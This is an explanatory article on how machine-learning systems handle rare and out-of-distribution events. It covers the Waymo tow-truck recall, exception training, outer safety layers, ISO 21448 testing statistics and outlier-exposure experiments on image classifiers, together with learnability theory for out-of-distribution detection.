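# Training AI on exceptions and adding outer safety layers for rare, unfamiliar events

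## Rare events, training on exceptions, and layers around a model

Machine-learning systems drive taxis, sort medical images and forecast storms. They learn from examples, so they tend to do worst on events that were rare or missing in those examples. Where a mistake can injure someone, a few failures on such events can outweigh a long record of success on ordinary ones. To reduce this risk, engineers commonly train the model on deliberately chosen exceptions and place safeguards around it that act when it fails.

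Two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on December 11, 2023 show where each remedy would apply. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup lay across a centre turn lane and part of the traffic lane beside it. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Neither car had riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The company updated its fleet between December 20 and January 12 and then filed a recall, which covered 444 vehicles according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024).

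Exception training, in this case, would mean adding real or simulated examples of vehicles being towed at many odd angles to the prediction model's training data. An outer layer would be a component outside that model, such as a check that brakes whenever a large object comes too close to the car's path, regardless of how the model predicts the object will move. (Waymo described its own repair only as a software update.) More pickups in the training data may not help the model with a boat that has slid off its trailer, while a distance check can fail if the distance is measured inaccurately.

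### Terms

"Exception training" is a descriptive phrase for training a model on deliberately chosen rare, abnormal or failure-provoking examples. It covers several methods that researchers call by separate names. In outlier exposure, they train a classifier to be uncertain on a set of auxiliary outliers so that it also flags outliers it has not seen. In adversarial training, they search for inputs on which the model fails and train it on those inputs. They also build synthetic scenarios, in a simulator or with a generative model, when waiting for the real event would take too long or hurt someone.

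An outer layer is any safeguard outside the model that can check, block, replace or hand over its decision. The monitor determines at run time whether the model may stay in control, and the fallback is the action or controller that takes over if it may not. Abstention means that the model makes no decision, and the case then usually goes to a person. Robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to requests from the vehicle without driving it directly.

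Both remedies are meant for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. In his talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for in-distribution inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. If most inputs in real use come from a region that the training data covered poorly, the model's error can be arbitrarily large.

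Covariate shift is one common way for inputs to leave a model's training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given input, stays the same. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in both settings.

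### Three kinds of event

Some events are rare but present in the training data. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, so the detector may never learn to recognize it.

Other rare events are absent from the training data but foreseeable. A fleet that has driven only on dry and wet roads has no data on ice, but its engineers know that roads freeze. This group includes gray swans, which are events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record or training data, such as a storm stronger than any that forecasters have measured.

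The rest are novel outliers, which are OOD events of a kind that neither the training exceptions nor the designers' list of hazards included. Philip Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a likely example. Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because the training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow coats are common, but few hazard analysts would think to list the color as a hazard.

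Whether an event counts as foreseeable depends on how finely one describes it. A towed vehicle was surely foreseeable in 2023, but probably no one had anticipated a pickup towed backwards, at a persistent angle, by a truck driving straight down a turn lane. Koopman adds that an edge case may consist entirely of familiar things. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a car should eventually drive on past a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and stay stopped for a construction worker holding one up.

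The car industry has a standard with a similar division in it. ISO 21448, or in full ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a sensing system that cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in the electronics and software. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four areas into which ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios:

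- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3.

Here, "known" means identified by engineers, whether or not the training data contain it. Hazardous events that are rare in the data, or absent from it but foreseeable, would therefore normally fall in Area 2, and novel outliers in Area 3. The fit is imperfect because a hazardous scene can go unnoticed among millions of training images. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also gives samples from outside the training distribution as its example of the unknown and unsafe class, which would put ice there even if every engineer on the project had thought of it.

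Engineers can collect or simulate examples for Area 2, but they have none to collect for Area 3. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the standard explicitly allows for unknown situations without any training data. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard supplies no method for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are, according to the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). SOTIF is the abbreviation of the standard's title.

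### Risk as a sum over kinds of event

For each kind of event k, let fₖ be how often it occurs per kilometre, mₖ the chance that the model fails when it occurs, and qₖ the chance that the outer layers fail once the model has failed. The rate of harmful failures is then

R = Σₖ fₖ × mₖ × qₖ

Suppose a car meets some kind of obstacle once per million kilometres, the model mishandles one such obstacle in ten, and the layers miss one in twenty of those errors. Harm follows once per 200 million kilometres. Exception training lowers mₖ: if it brings the model's failures down to one in a hundred, the interval grows to 2 billion kilometres. Outer layers lower qₖ. An operator can also lower fₖ, by keeping the cars off the road in snow, for instance, but that shrinks the service. (A fuller version would weight each kind by the severity of the harm.)

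Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a similar decomposition from the annexes of ISO 21448, in which the expected rate of hazardous behaviour equals the frequency of a triggering condition times the probability that the system misbehaves under it. They also examine redundant channels, which engineers hope to test separately and then combine the results. This works only if the channels share no failure modes, or if the statistical model accounts for the ones they share.

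This is why qₖ has to be a conditional probability, measured on the cases where the model has failed. A monitor that catches 95% of errors in ordinary weather may catch far fewer in fog, because the fog degrades the monitor's camera along with the model's. When one condition disables several safeguards at once, the result is called a common-cause failure.

The two remedies also overlap. Outlier exposure happens during training, but a classifier's uncertainty about a strange image protects people only when something outside the classifier acts on it. The benefit of outlier exposure therefore appears largely in the formula's qₖ term.

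### What a clean record proves

Engineers must often estimate these factors for rare events from tests in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three is the standard tool. If n independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is p ≈ 3/n. An emergency brake that passes 300 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does not cause the effect, and raises the question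 of how thoroughly the investigators looked.

For driving, distance replaces the number of trials. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula from ISO 21448. A car must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without failure, where A is the highest acceptable rate of harm and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is worse than that. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, applied this calculation to deaths on American roads. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, at a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure. The RAND report, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

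The bound also assumes that the trials resemble one another and resemble later use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, Koopman objected that every software update or change in the environment potentially invalidates the miles before it. Under the test that Betschinske and colleagues describe, the car fails if one hazardous event occurs before the end. The engineers may not then extend the drive, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system by luck. Depending on how severe the event could have been, they must modify the car and start a new test.

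Encountering 300 natural instances of an event that happens once per billion kilometres would take 300 billion kilometres of driving. Engineers can stage the event instead, but only if they have thought of it.

### The heavy-tail argument

Here, a distribution has a heavy tail when very many individually rare kinds of event together carry a large share of the risk. If there are 100,000 kinds of event and each occurs once per billion kilometres, together they occur once per 10,000 kilometres. If engineers train the model on half of these kinds and every repair works perfectly, the remaining 50,000 kinds together still occur once per 20,000 kilometres, so making 50,000 successful repairs only halves the rate.

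The engineers must also find the kinds of event before they can train on them. If events arrive independently, the chance that a fleet has not encountered a kind of frequency f after D kilometres is e^(−fD). After 100 million kilometres, the fleet in this example has encountered about 10% of the kinds, and perfect repairs have lengthened the interval from 10,000 to about 11,000 kilometres. After a billion kilometres, it has encountered 63%, and the interval is about 27,000 kilometres. After five billion, fewer than 1% of the kinds remain to be found. This assumes that all kinds are equally frequent, which is unlikely in practice. If the risk is instead divided evenly among kinds that occur once per million, ten million, hundred million, billion and ten billion kilometres, each further fifth of the risk takes roughly ten times as much driving to find as the previous one.

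Koopman's NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each kind about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testers see only 1% of them, and after all the repairs the car still meets a surprise once per 1.01 million miles. The overall rate starts out the same in both cases, so the makers can't tell from it alone which case they are in, though they could look at how often a surprise repeats. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of rare surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing, and that vehicles will need a way to detect when something surprising is happening.

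In the 2026 essay, Koopman adds that engineers can train on a known edge case and still see the bad behaviour. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network maps sensor data to driving, but calls this speculation. He also concedes that developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks that point is easily a decade away, if they can reach it at all.

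Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reaches a similar conclusion from the way neural networks learn. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* argues that their training is local, so they generalise a modest distance from their examples and then fail systematically. Marcus cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer, which, according to Koopman, the driving system had not seen in training. A person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus believes a system should avoid the trailer because of an abstract rule against running into big things, even if it has never seen a trailer in that position. He thinks neural networks have no good way of acquiring such rules.

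The two arguments depend on each other more than either author makes explicit. Koopman's count of 100,000 kinds is a serious problem only if fixing one kind does little to fix the others, and Marcus asserts that this is so. If training on one kind also fixed a thousand related ones, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 100 families, each occurring once per 100 million miles, which is Koopman's hopeful case. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much training on one exception helps with others, which is an empirical question.

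### Two replies

One reply is that what a model learns from exceptions spreads further than Marcus allows, at least for models with broad training. Marcus based his theory on 1990s experiments with three-layer networks, and systems have changed a great deal since. Dietterich credits deep learning and vision foundation models (large networks that learn from very broad collections of images) with major improvements in detecting anomalies, but says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, is less hopeful about learning from data alone. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* analyses a simplified model with heavy-tailed scenarios and several valid responses to each, and conjectures that deep networks would scale even worse than the model suggests.

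Synthetic scenarios can also broaden the range of situations covered. Koopman complained in 2018 that simulation tests only things someone has thought of. Newer tools partly address this by searching through combinations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that lays out simulated scenes with features such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages. When a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the system flags a scenario from Area 3. Engineers can then treat it as known, in Area 2, and work on mitigations until it belongs in Area 1. Although no engineer has to imagine the particular combination, someone still has to supply the features to combine, so the system can't find a hazard that has no counterpart in the simulator.

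The other reply is that a backup need not recognise an event to respond safely to it. In a comment on alyssavance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argued that people avoid catastrophe more by acting conservatively when they can't classify what they see than by classifying it. For example, a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down. Koopman's 2018 talk describes an engineering version of this idea. Designers specify a region of safe operation, which they deliberately make smaller than it could be to keep it simple, and trigger a safety response whenever the system leaves it. A simpler "checker", which engineers build and verify with traditional methods, is solely responsible for safety, so nobody has to trust the learning component, or "doer". If this works, the number of kinds of event in the tail matters much less, since one rule can lower qₖ for thousands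 of kinds that no one has listed.

According to Waymo, the error in Phoenix was in the predicted motion of the pickup, so a check based on the pickup's measured position could in principle have helped without having to recognise towing. But designing such a check would not have been trivial, because cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass close to one another, and braking for each of them would make the taxi useless and perhaps dangerous to those behind it.

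Koopman's diagram of an autonomous vehicle applies the doer and checker arrangement to control and planning, but puts question marks beside perception. A checker needs distance measurements, and if they come from the network that missed the trailer, the checker will miss it too. Layers that call for help have a related problem, because the vehicle must first detect that it needs help, and Koopman writes in the 2026 essay that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly these cases. These layers also need a safe action to fall back on. A taxi on a quiet street can brake, but braking on a railway crossing may be the worst choice, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

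## Image classifiers trained on deliberate outliers

An outer layer can pass an unfamiliar image to a person only if some signal marks it as unfamiliar. The easiest signal to obtain is the classifier's own confidence, which comes with every prediction. Ordinary training does not teach the classifier to lower its confidence when an image shows an unfamiliar object. Outlier exposure teaches this by penalising confident predictions on images that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

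### Why a classifier can be sure about an unknown object

A classifier with K classes computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Suppose a classifier that knows only cars and trucks receives a photograph of a dog, and its logits are 1 for car and 6 for truck. Because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, the probability of "truck" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. This is a reasonable measure of which of the two the dog resembles more, but it does not measure whether the dog is either.

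In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. The network had learned the features that distinguish trucks from cars, and the dogs shared enough of them.

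Examining a network's internal features does not necessarily help detect outliers. In another experiment, a larger network could tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, but its internal features for dogs were nearly the same as those for cats. A detector that measured the distance between features and ignored confidence did barely better than chance.

Confidence can also be misleadingly low for normal images. Many photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes in its usual version, show objects from several classes at once. A classifier should be unsure which label to give these photographs, even though they are normal images. Li and colleagues found that confidence separated them from images of unknown classes only slightly better than chance. Their title refers to this difference between uncertainty about which class an image belongs to and uncertainty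 about whether it belongs to any.

### How outlier exposure works

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from a classifier that already works and a large auxiliary set of images from outside its classes. The outliers need no labels, because the training target is the same for all of them: equal probability for every class. The classifier then trains on both kinds of image at once, and minimises

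L = E[−ln p_y(x)] + λ × E[H(U; p(x′))]

In the first term, x is a normal image and y its correct class, so this is the usual cross-entropy loss. In the second, x′ is an outlier, U is the uniform distribution that gives each class 1/K, and H is the cross-entropy between U and the classifier's output:

H(U; p) = −(1/K) × Σₖ ln pₖ

The weight λ determines how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

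If a three-class classifier outputs probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on an outlier, the outlier loss is −(ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.01)/3, or about 3.08. A less confident output of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives a loss of about 1.11. This is just above the minimum of ln 3, or about 1.10, which occurs when all three probabilities are equal.

The derivative of H with respect to the logit zₖ, which determines the size of the correction, is pₖ − 1/K. For the confident output, it is 0.65 for the leading class and −0.32 for each of the others, so gradient descent lowers the leading logit and raises the other two. For the uncertain output, it is 0.07 for the leading class and −0.03 for each of the others, so training barely changes the network.

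After training, engineers choose a threshold for the classifier's highest probability, and the system treats any image that falls below it as an outlier. They typically set the threshold so that a high fraction of normal images passes, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. For example, if 95% of held-out normal images have a top probability above 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 would flag one normal image in 20. Setting the threshold this way requires no outliers, but it doesn't give engineers an estimate of how many outliers will get through.

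### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tried the method on five sets of normal images: house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, a 200-class reduction of ImageNet (Tiny ImageNet), and scenes in 365 categories (Places365). The training outliers for SVHN and both CIFAR sets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Those for Tiny ImageNet and Places365 came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The researchers then tested each classifier on outliers from other sources, such as random noise, blobs, textures, emojis, and photographs of other scenes and objects.

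The training and test outliers could not overlap, so the team removed every CIFAR image from the web collection and every image in the 1,000-class ImageNet from the larger ImageNet. Unlike some earlier researchers, they also didn't tune the method separately for each test set.

They reported two main measures. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The table gives averages over all test outliers, in per cent.

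| Normal images | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

These are large improvements, and some extended to outliers very different from those used in training. After training with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers, the house-number classifier became better at flagging emojis and photographed letters. This is evidence against the strongest form of Marcus's claim that networks generalise only a modest distance from their examples.

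Despite the average gains, exposure to outliers gave little or no benefit in some tests. When the normal images were CIFAR-100 and the test outliers CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%. On 69 kinds of scene missing from its 365 categories, the scene classifier had an FPR95 of 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after. In both cases, the outliers look much like the normal images, as a new kind of vehicle would look much like familiar ones to a driving system.

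The disjointness rule also doesn't ensure that the test outliers are novel, because it kept the same images from appearing in both training and testing, but not the same kinds of things. For instance, CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, and removing those images from a web collection of 80 million probably left many other pickups in it.

When outliers are rare, a false-positive rate of 9.5% means that most alarms are false. The tests contained one outlier for every five normal images. If only one image in 10,000 were an outlier, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch 95 of the 100 outliers in a million images and raise about 95,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,000 for each outlier caught. Without training on outliers, it would raise about 349,000. A person reviewing the flagged images would soon stop looking carefully, and a car that braked for each of them could not operate.

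### Which outliers help

Variety mattered more than quantity in the 2018 experiments. Fifty thousand images from the web collection worked nearly as well as the whole of it. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on outliers from only ten CIFAR-100 classes scored 78.5% on average precision, a measure that takes the rarity of outliers into account. It scored 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more barely helped. Koopman's heavy-tail argument depends on how many other kinds of event each repair covers, and here the first 30 kinds gave nearly all the benefit of 100. But all 100 came from one collection of small photographs, so the scores may have levelled off only because the remaining classes added little that was new.

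Hendrycks and colleagues got poor results from synthetic outliers. When they added noise to normal images and used these as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. They also tested an earlier method that trains the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one generates images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, AUROC rose from 88.1% to 89.6%, but FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real, varied outliers then raised AUROC to 97.2% and cut FPR95 to 11.8%.

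Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had more success with a GAN by specifying what it should produce. They define near outliers as images that look like the normal ones but differ in meaning, and far outliers as images that differ in both appearance and meaning. They penalised their GAN for images that looked unlike the training set and rewarded it for images on which several separately trained classifiers disagreed. From ImageNet, for example, it produced jumbles of patches from the original classes, which looked close to the real photographs but showed no recognisable object.

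They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with three different outlier sets and tested each on Tiny ImageNet, which none of them had used for exposure. For one of the two network designs, AUROC was 81.8% without exposure, 82.8% with house numbers as outliers, 83.0% with CIFAR-10 and 85.6% with near outliers that the GAN had generated from CIFAR-100. The order was the same for the other design. Nearer outliers helped more, although the whole range was less than four points. All three outlier sets were fairly narrow, and none was a broad web collection like the one from 2018, so the comparison doesn't establish that generated near outliers are better than real, varied ones.

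Concentrating on near outliers can also have a drawback. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the hardest outliers during training, the classifier got better at detecting the hardest test cases but slightly worse at flagging plain noise. A designer who trains only on near outliers might therefore lose some protection against a broken camera.

More recent methods synthesise outliers inside the network instead of using outlier images. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) takes the internal features of two normal images from different classes, h₁ and h₂, and mixes them as a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂, with a random a between 0 and 1. An auxiliary part of the network learns to treat these mixtures as outliers, while the main classifier trains only on normal images. *BootOOD* reports that the method rivals outlier exposure on images that resemble the known classes, and keeps or improves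 accuracy on normal images. However, the mixtures always lie between known classes. The dogs that a network took for trucks lay on top of a known class, so it is unclear how much training on the space between classes would help with them.

Another approach is to add an extra class for "anything else" and train it on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Four classes are an extreme case, but in this test, training on outliers helped the network recognize similar outliers, while it assigned unknown objects to a known class if they resembled that class more closely.

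### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure by training a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with and without exposure to an outlier set called TIN-597. They repeated each run three times. Exposure improved detection on most of six test sets with new classes. It did not help on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so different from the photographs in the outlier set.

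They then measured how well the networks recognised the ten known classes under covariate shift, which the 2018 paper had not done. The test images were either pictures of the same kinds of object from other collections or CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow, frost and motion blur. Exposure cut accuracy by over 10% across these tests and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

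Training on outliers can make a classifier less accurate on altered images of familiar classes, such as a truck in fog, though the reason is not obvious. Accuracy falls only when the order of the classes changes. If a network's probability for "truck" drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and every other class stays lower, the answer is still correct. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. One plausible mechanism is that the outlier loss weakens any feature that favors one class on outlier images. Some of those features, such as a straight edge or a patch of sky, would also have helped to identify a truck in fog. The normal training images include no foggy trucks labeled "truck", so nothing in the loss protects those features. Once the logits are close together, a little blur can give the wrong class the highest score.

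The original method may have encouraged this. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using validation outliers, some of which were normal images with speckle noise, inverted colours or shuffled colour channels. A speckled photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so counting it as an outlier treats a change in conditions as a new kind of object.

The two papers report different effects on error for ordinary images. In the 2018 paper, fine-tuning with outliers raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Li and colleagues used a different network and a different outlier set, and neither paper shows which difference explains the conflicting results. The loss function therefore doesn't inevitably cause the harm, but a developer can't rule it out in advance.

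How much it matters depends on frequencies. In the formula R = Σₖ fₖ × mₖ × qₖ, exposure lowers qₖ for new objects and can raise mₖ for familiar objects in bad conditions. Suppose that fog affects one image in 1,000 and an unknown object appears in one in 100,000. If exposure adds ten percentage points to the error rate in fog, it causes one extra error per 10,000 images. If it also reduces the share of unknown objects that slip through from 40% to 10%, it prevents one miss per 333,000. The extra errors outnumber the prevented misses by about 33 to 1. Some of the foggy errors would come with low confidence, so the threshold would catch them, but it would have to catch about 97% of them just to break even. (With fog as rare as unknown objects, exposure would come out ahead.)

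Li and colleagues conclude that developers must choose deliberately between recognising familiar things under new conditions and detecting that conditions are new, but a driving system needs both. Developers can reduce the conflict by leaving the main classifier unchanged and putting the detector in a separate network, though that network would still have to distinguish a truck in fog from an unknown object.

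### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used small networks and thumbnail images. Larger models trained on far more data detect outliers better. Li and colleagues compared 14 networks without outlier exposure, using the 1,000-class ImageNet as the normal set. They define FPR95 as the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images, which reverses the 2018 paper's definition. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside those 1,000, a standard ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the outliers using its highest class probability. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. The average FPR95 across all 14 networks and three outlier sets was 66.5%.

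Pretraining may help partly through accidental exposure. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply among models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, even though accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Those models had already been trained on images from the "unknown" classes. When a model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to tell which test images are new to it, so good results on such tests may not carry over to images that are truly new.

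To find out how much better any detector could do with the same features, the team trained a simple linear classifier on both normal images and outliers. A real system would not have these outliers to train on. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect when it used features from the largest DINOv2 model. In a smaller model, the 32 feature directions that best identified ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. This may be one reason exposure to one set of outliers does not always help in detecting another.

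Much of the work in 2026 concerns vision-language models such as CLIP. These models train an image encoder and a text encoder together on hundreds of millions of captioned images, then classify an image by how closely it matches the text for each class (*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Designers can then supply outliers as words by adding "negative" labels, which name things outside the known classes. An image that matches these labels better than the class names counts as an outlier.

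Detection depends heavily on the choice of words. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares an existing method, NegLabel, with a new one on ImageNet, using the same CLIP encoder. The average FPR95 was 48.1% for NegLabel and 42.8% for the new method with one source of words, and 30.6% and 26.9% with another. Changing the source lowered the rate by about 16 to 18 points, compared with four or five for changing the method. With the best combination, the rate was 2% on photographs of plants and animals but 43% on textures, perhaps because textures are harder to name.

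Other researchers still train vision-language models on auxiliary or synthetic outlier images. *Beyond Raw Similarity*, a November 2026 paper, reviews both approaches and finds that they often depend heavily on the quality of the stand-in outliers, which limits their robustness in real use. Hendrycks and colleagues had found much the same dependence in small models.

### What a detector can learn without outliers

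Learning theory partly explains why detectors depend so much on assumptions about the outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a learner that receives labelled normal images but no outliers, and must produce a classifier that sorts normal images into their classes and marks everything else as out-of-distribution (OOD). A "world" combines a distribution of normal images with a distribution of outliers. Detection is learnable over a family of worlds if one algorithm approaches the best classifier available to it in every world, with an error bound that depends only on the number of training images and shrinks to zero as that number grows.

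Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable if the family of possible distributions is unrestricted, unless all the classifiers available to the learner draw the same line between normal and OOD data. Overlap between the normal and OOD distributions causes the problem. If both can produce the same blurry picture, whether the learner should accept it depends on how common outliers are, which the learner cannot determine from normal training images.

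The second impossibility result removes the overlap, so that no image can be both normal and an outlier. Detection is still not learnable over the family of all such worlds if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one available classifier marks it as OOD.
- The available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into normal and OOD in every possible way.
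- There is no finite limit on how many inputs an available classifier can accept as normal.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. That property normally guarantees that learning works in ordinary supervised learning, but not here. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

Some of these conditions fail in practice, which leaves room for positive results. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable by a large enough network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number is enormous. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^7,398 possible images. When there is only one normal class, the theory also requires the learner to be able to use nearly every possible way of dividing those images. A more useful result is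 that detection of far outliers is learnable if a fixed gap separates them from all normal images and the learner and input space meet suitable conditions. Fang and colleagues call the question open for near outliers, which may overlap with normal images.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability. That definition, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform, requires the number of training images needed for a given accuracy to be the same for every world in the family. Under the non-uniform version, the algorithm must eventually stop and give a good answer, but the number of images it needs may depend on the world it is in.

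| Assumption about normal images and outliers | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of known size between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a density that varies smoothly to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a convex normal region (two or more dimensions) | Not in general | Not in general |
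| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal images with a density | Yes | Not in general |

The smoothness condition can apply to either the normal images or the outliers. It allows some detection of near outliers without a fixed gap, which is the most encouraging result in the table.

The first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility result because it holds without restricting the learner's classifiers, and it disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps. A learner that accepts images in the gaps might accept every outlier, while one that rejects them might also reject most normal images. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such world, where α is the share of outliers. Accepting every image gives an error of α. If 1% of images are outliers, the bound is 0.99%, so in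 the worst case a detector is hardly better than none, and its possible advantage shrinks as outliers become rarer.

These are worst cases over very large families of worlds. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks are easier than these worst cases. Neither paper covers outlier exposure directly, since both assume that training includes no outliers. Exposure gives the learner information about one outlier distribution, and the experiments above suggest that this helps with other outlier distributions to the extent that they resemble the first.

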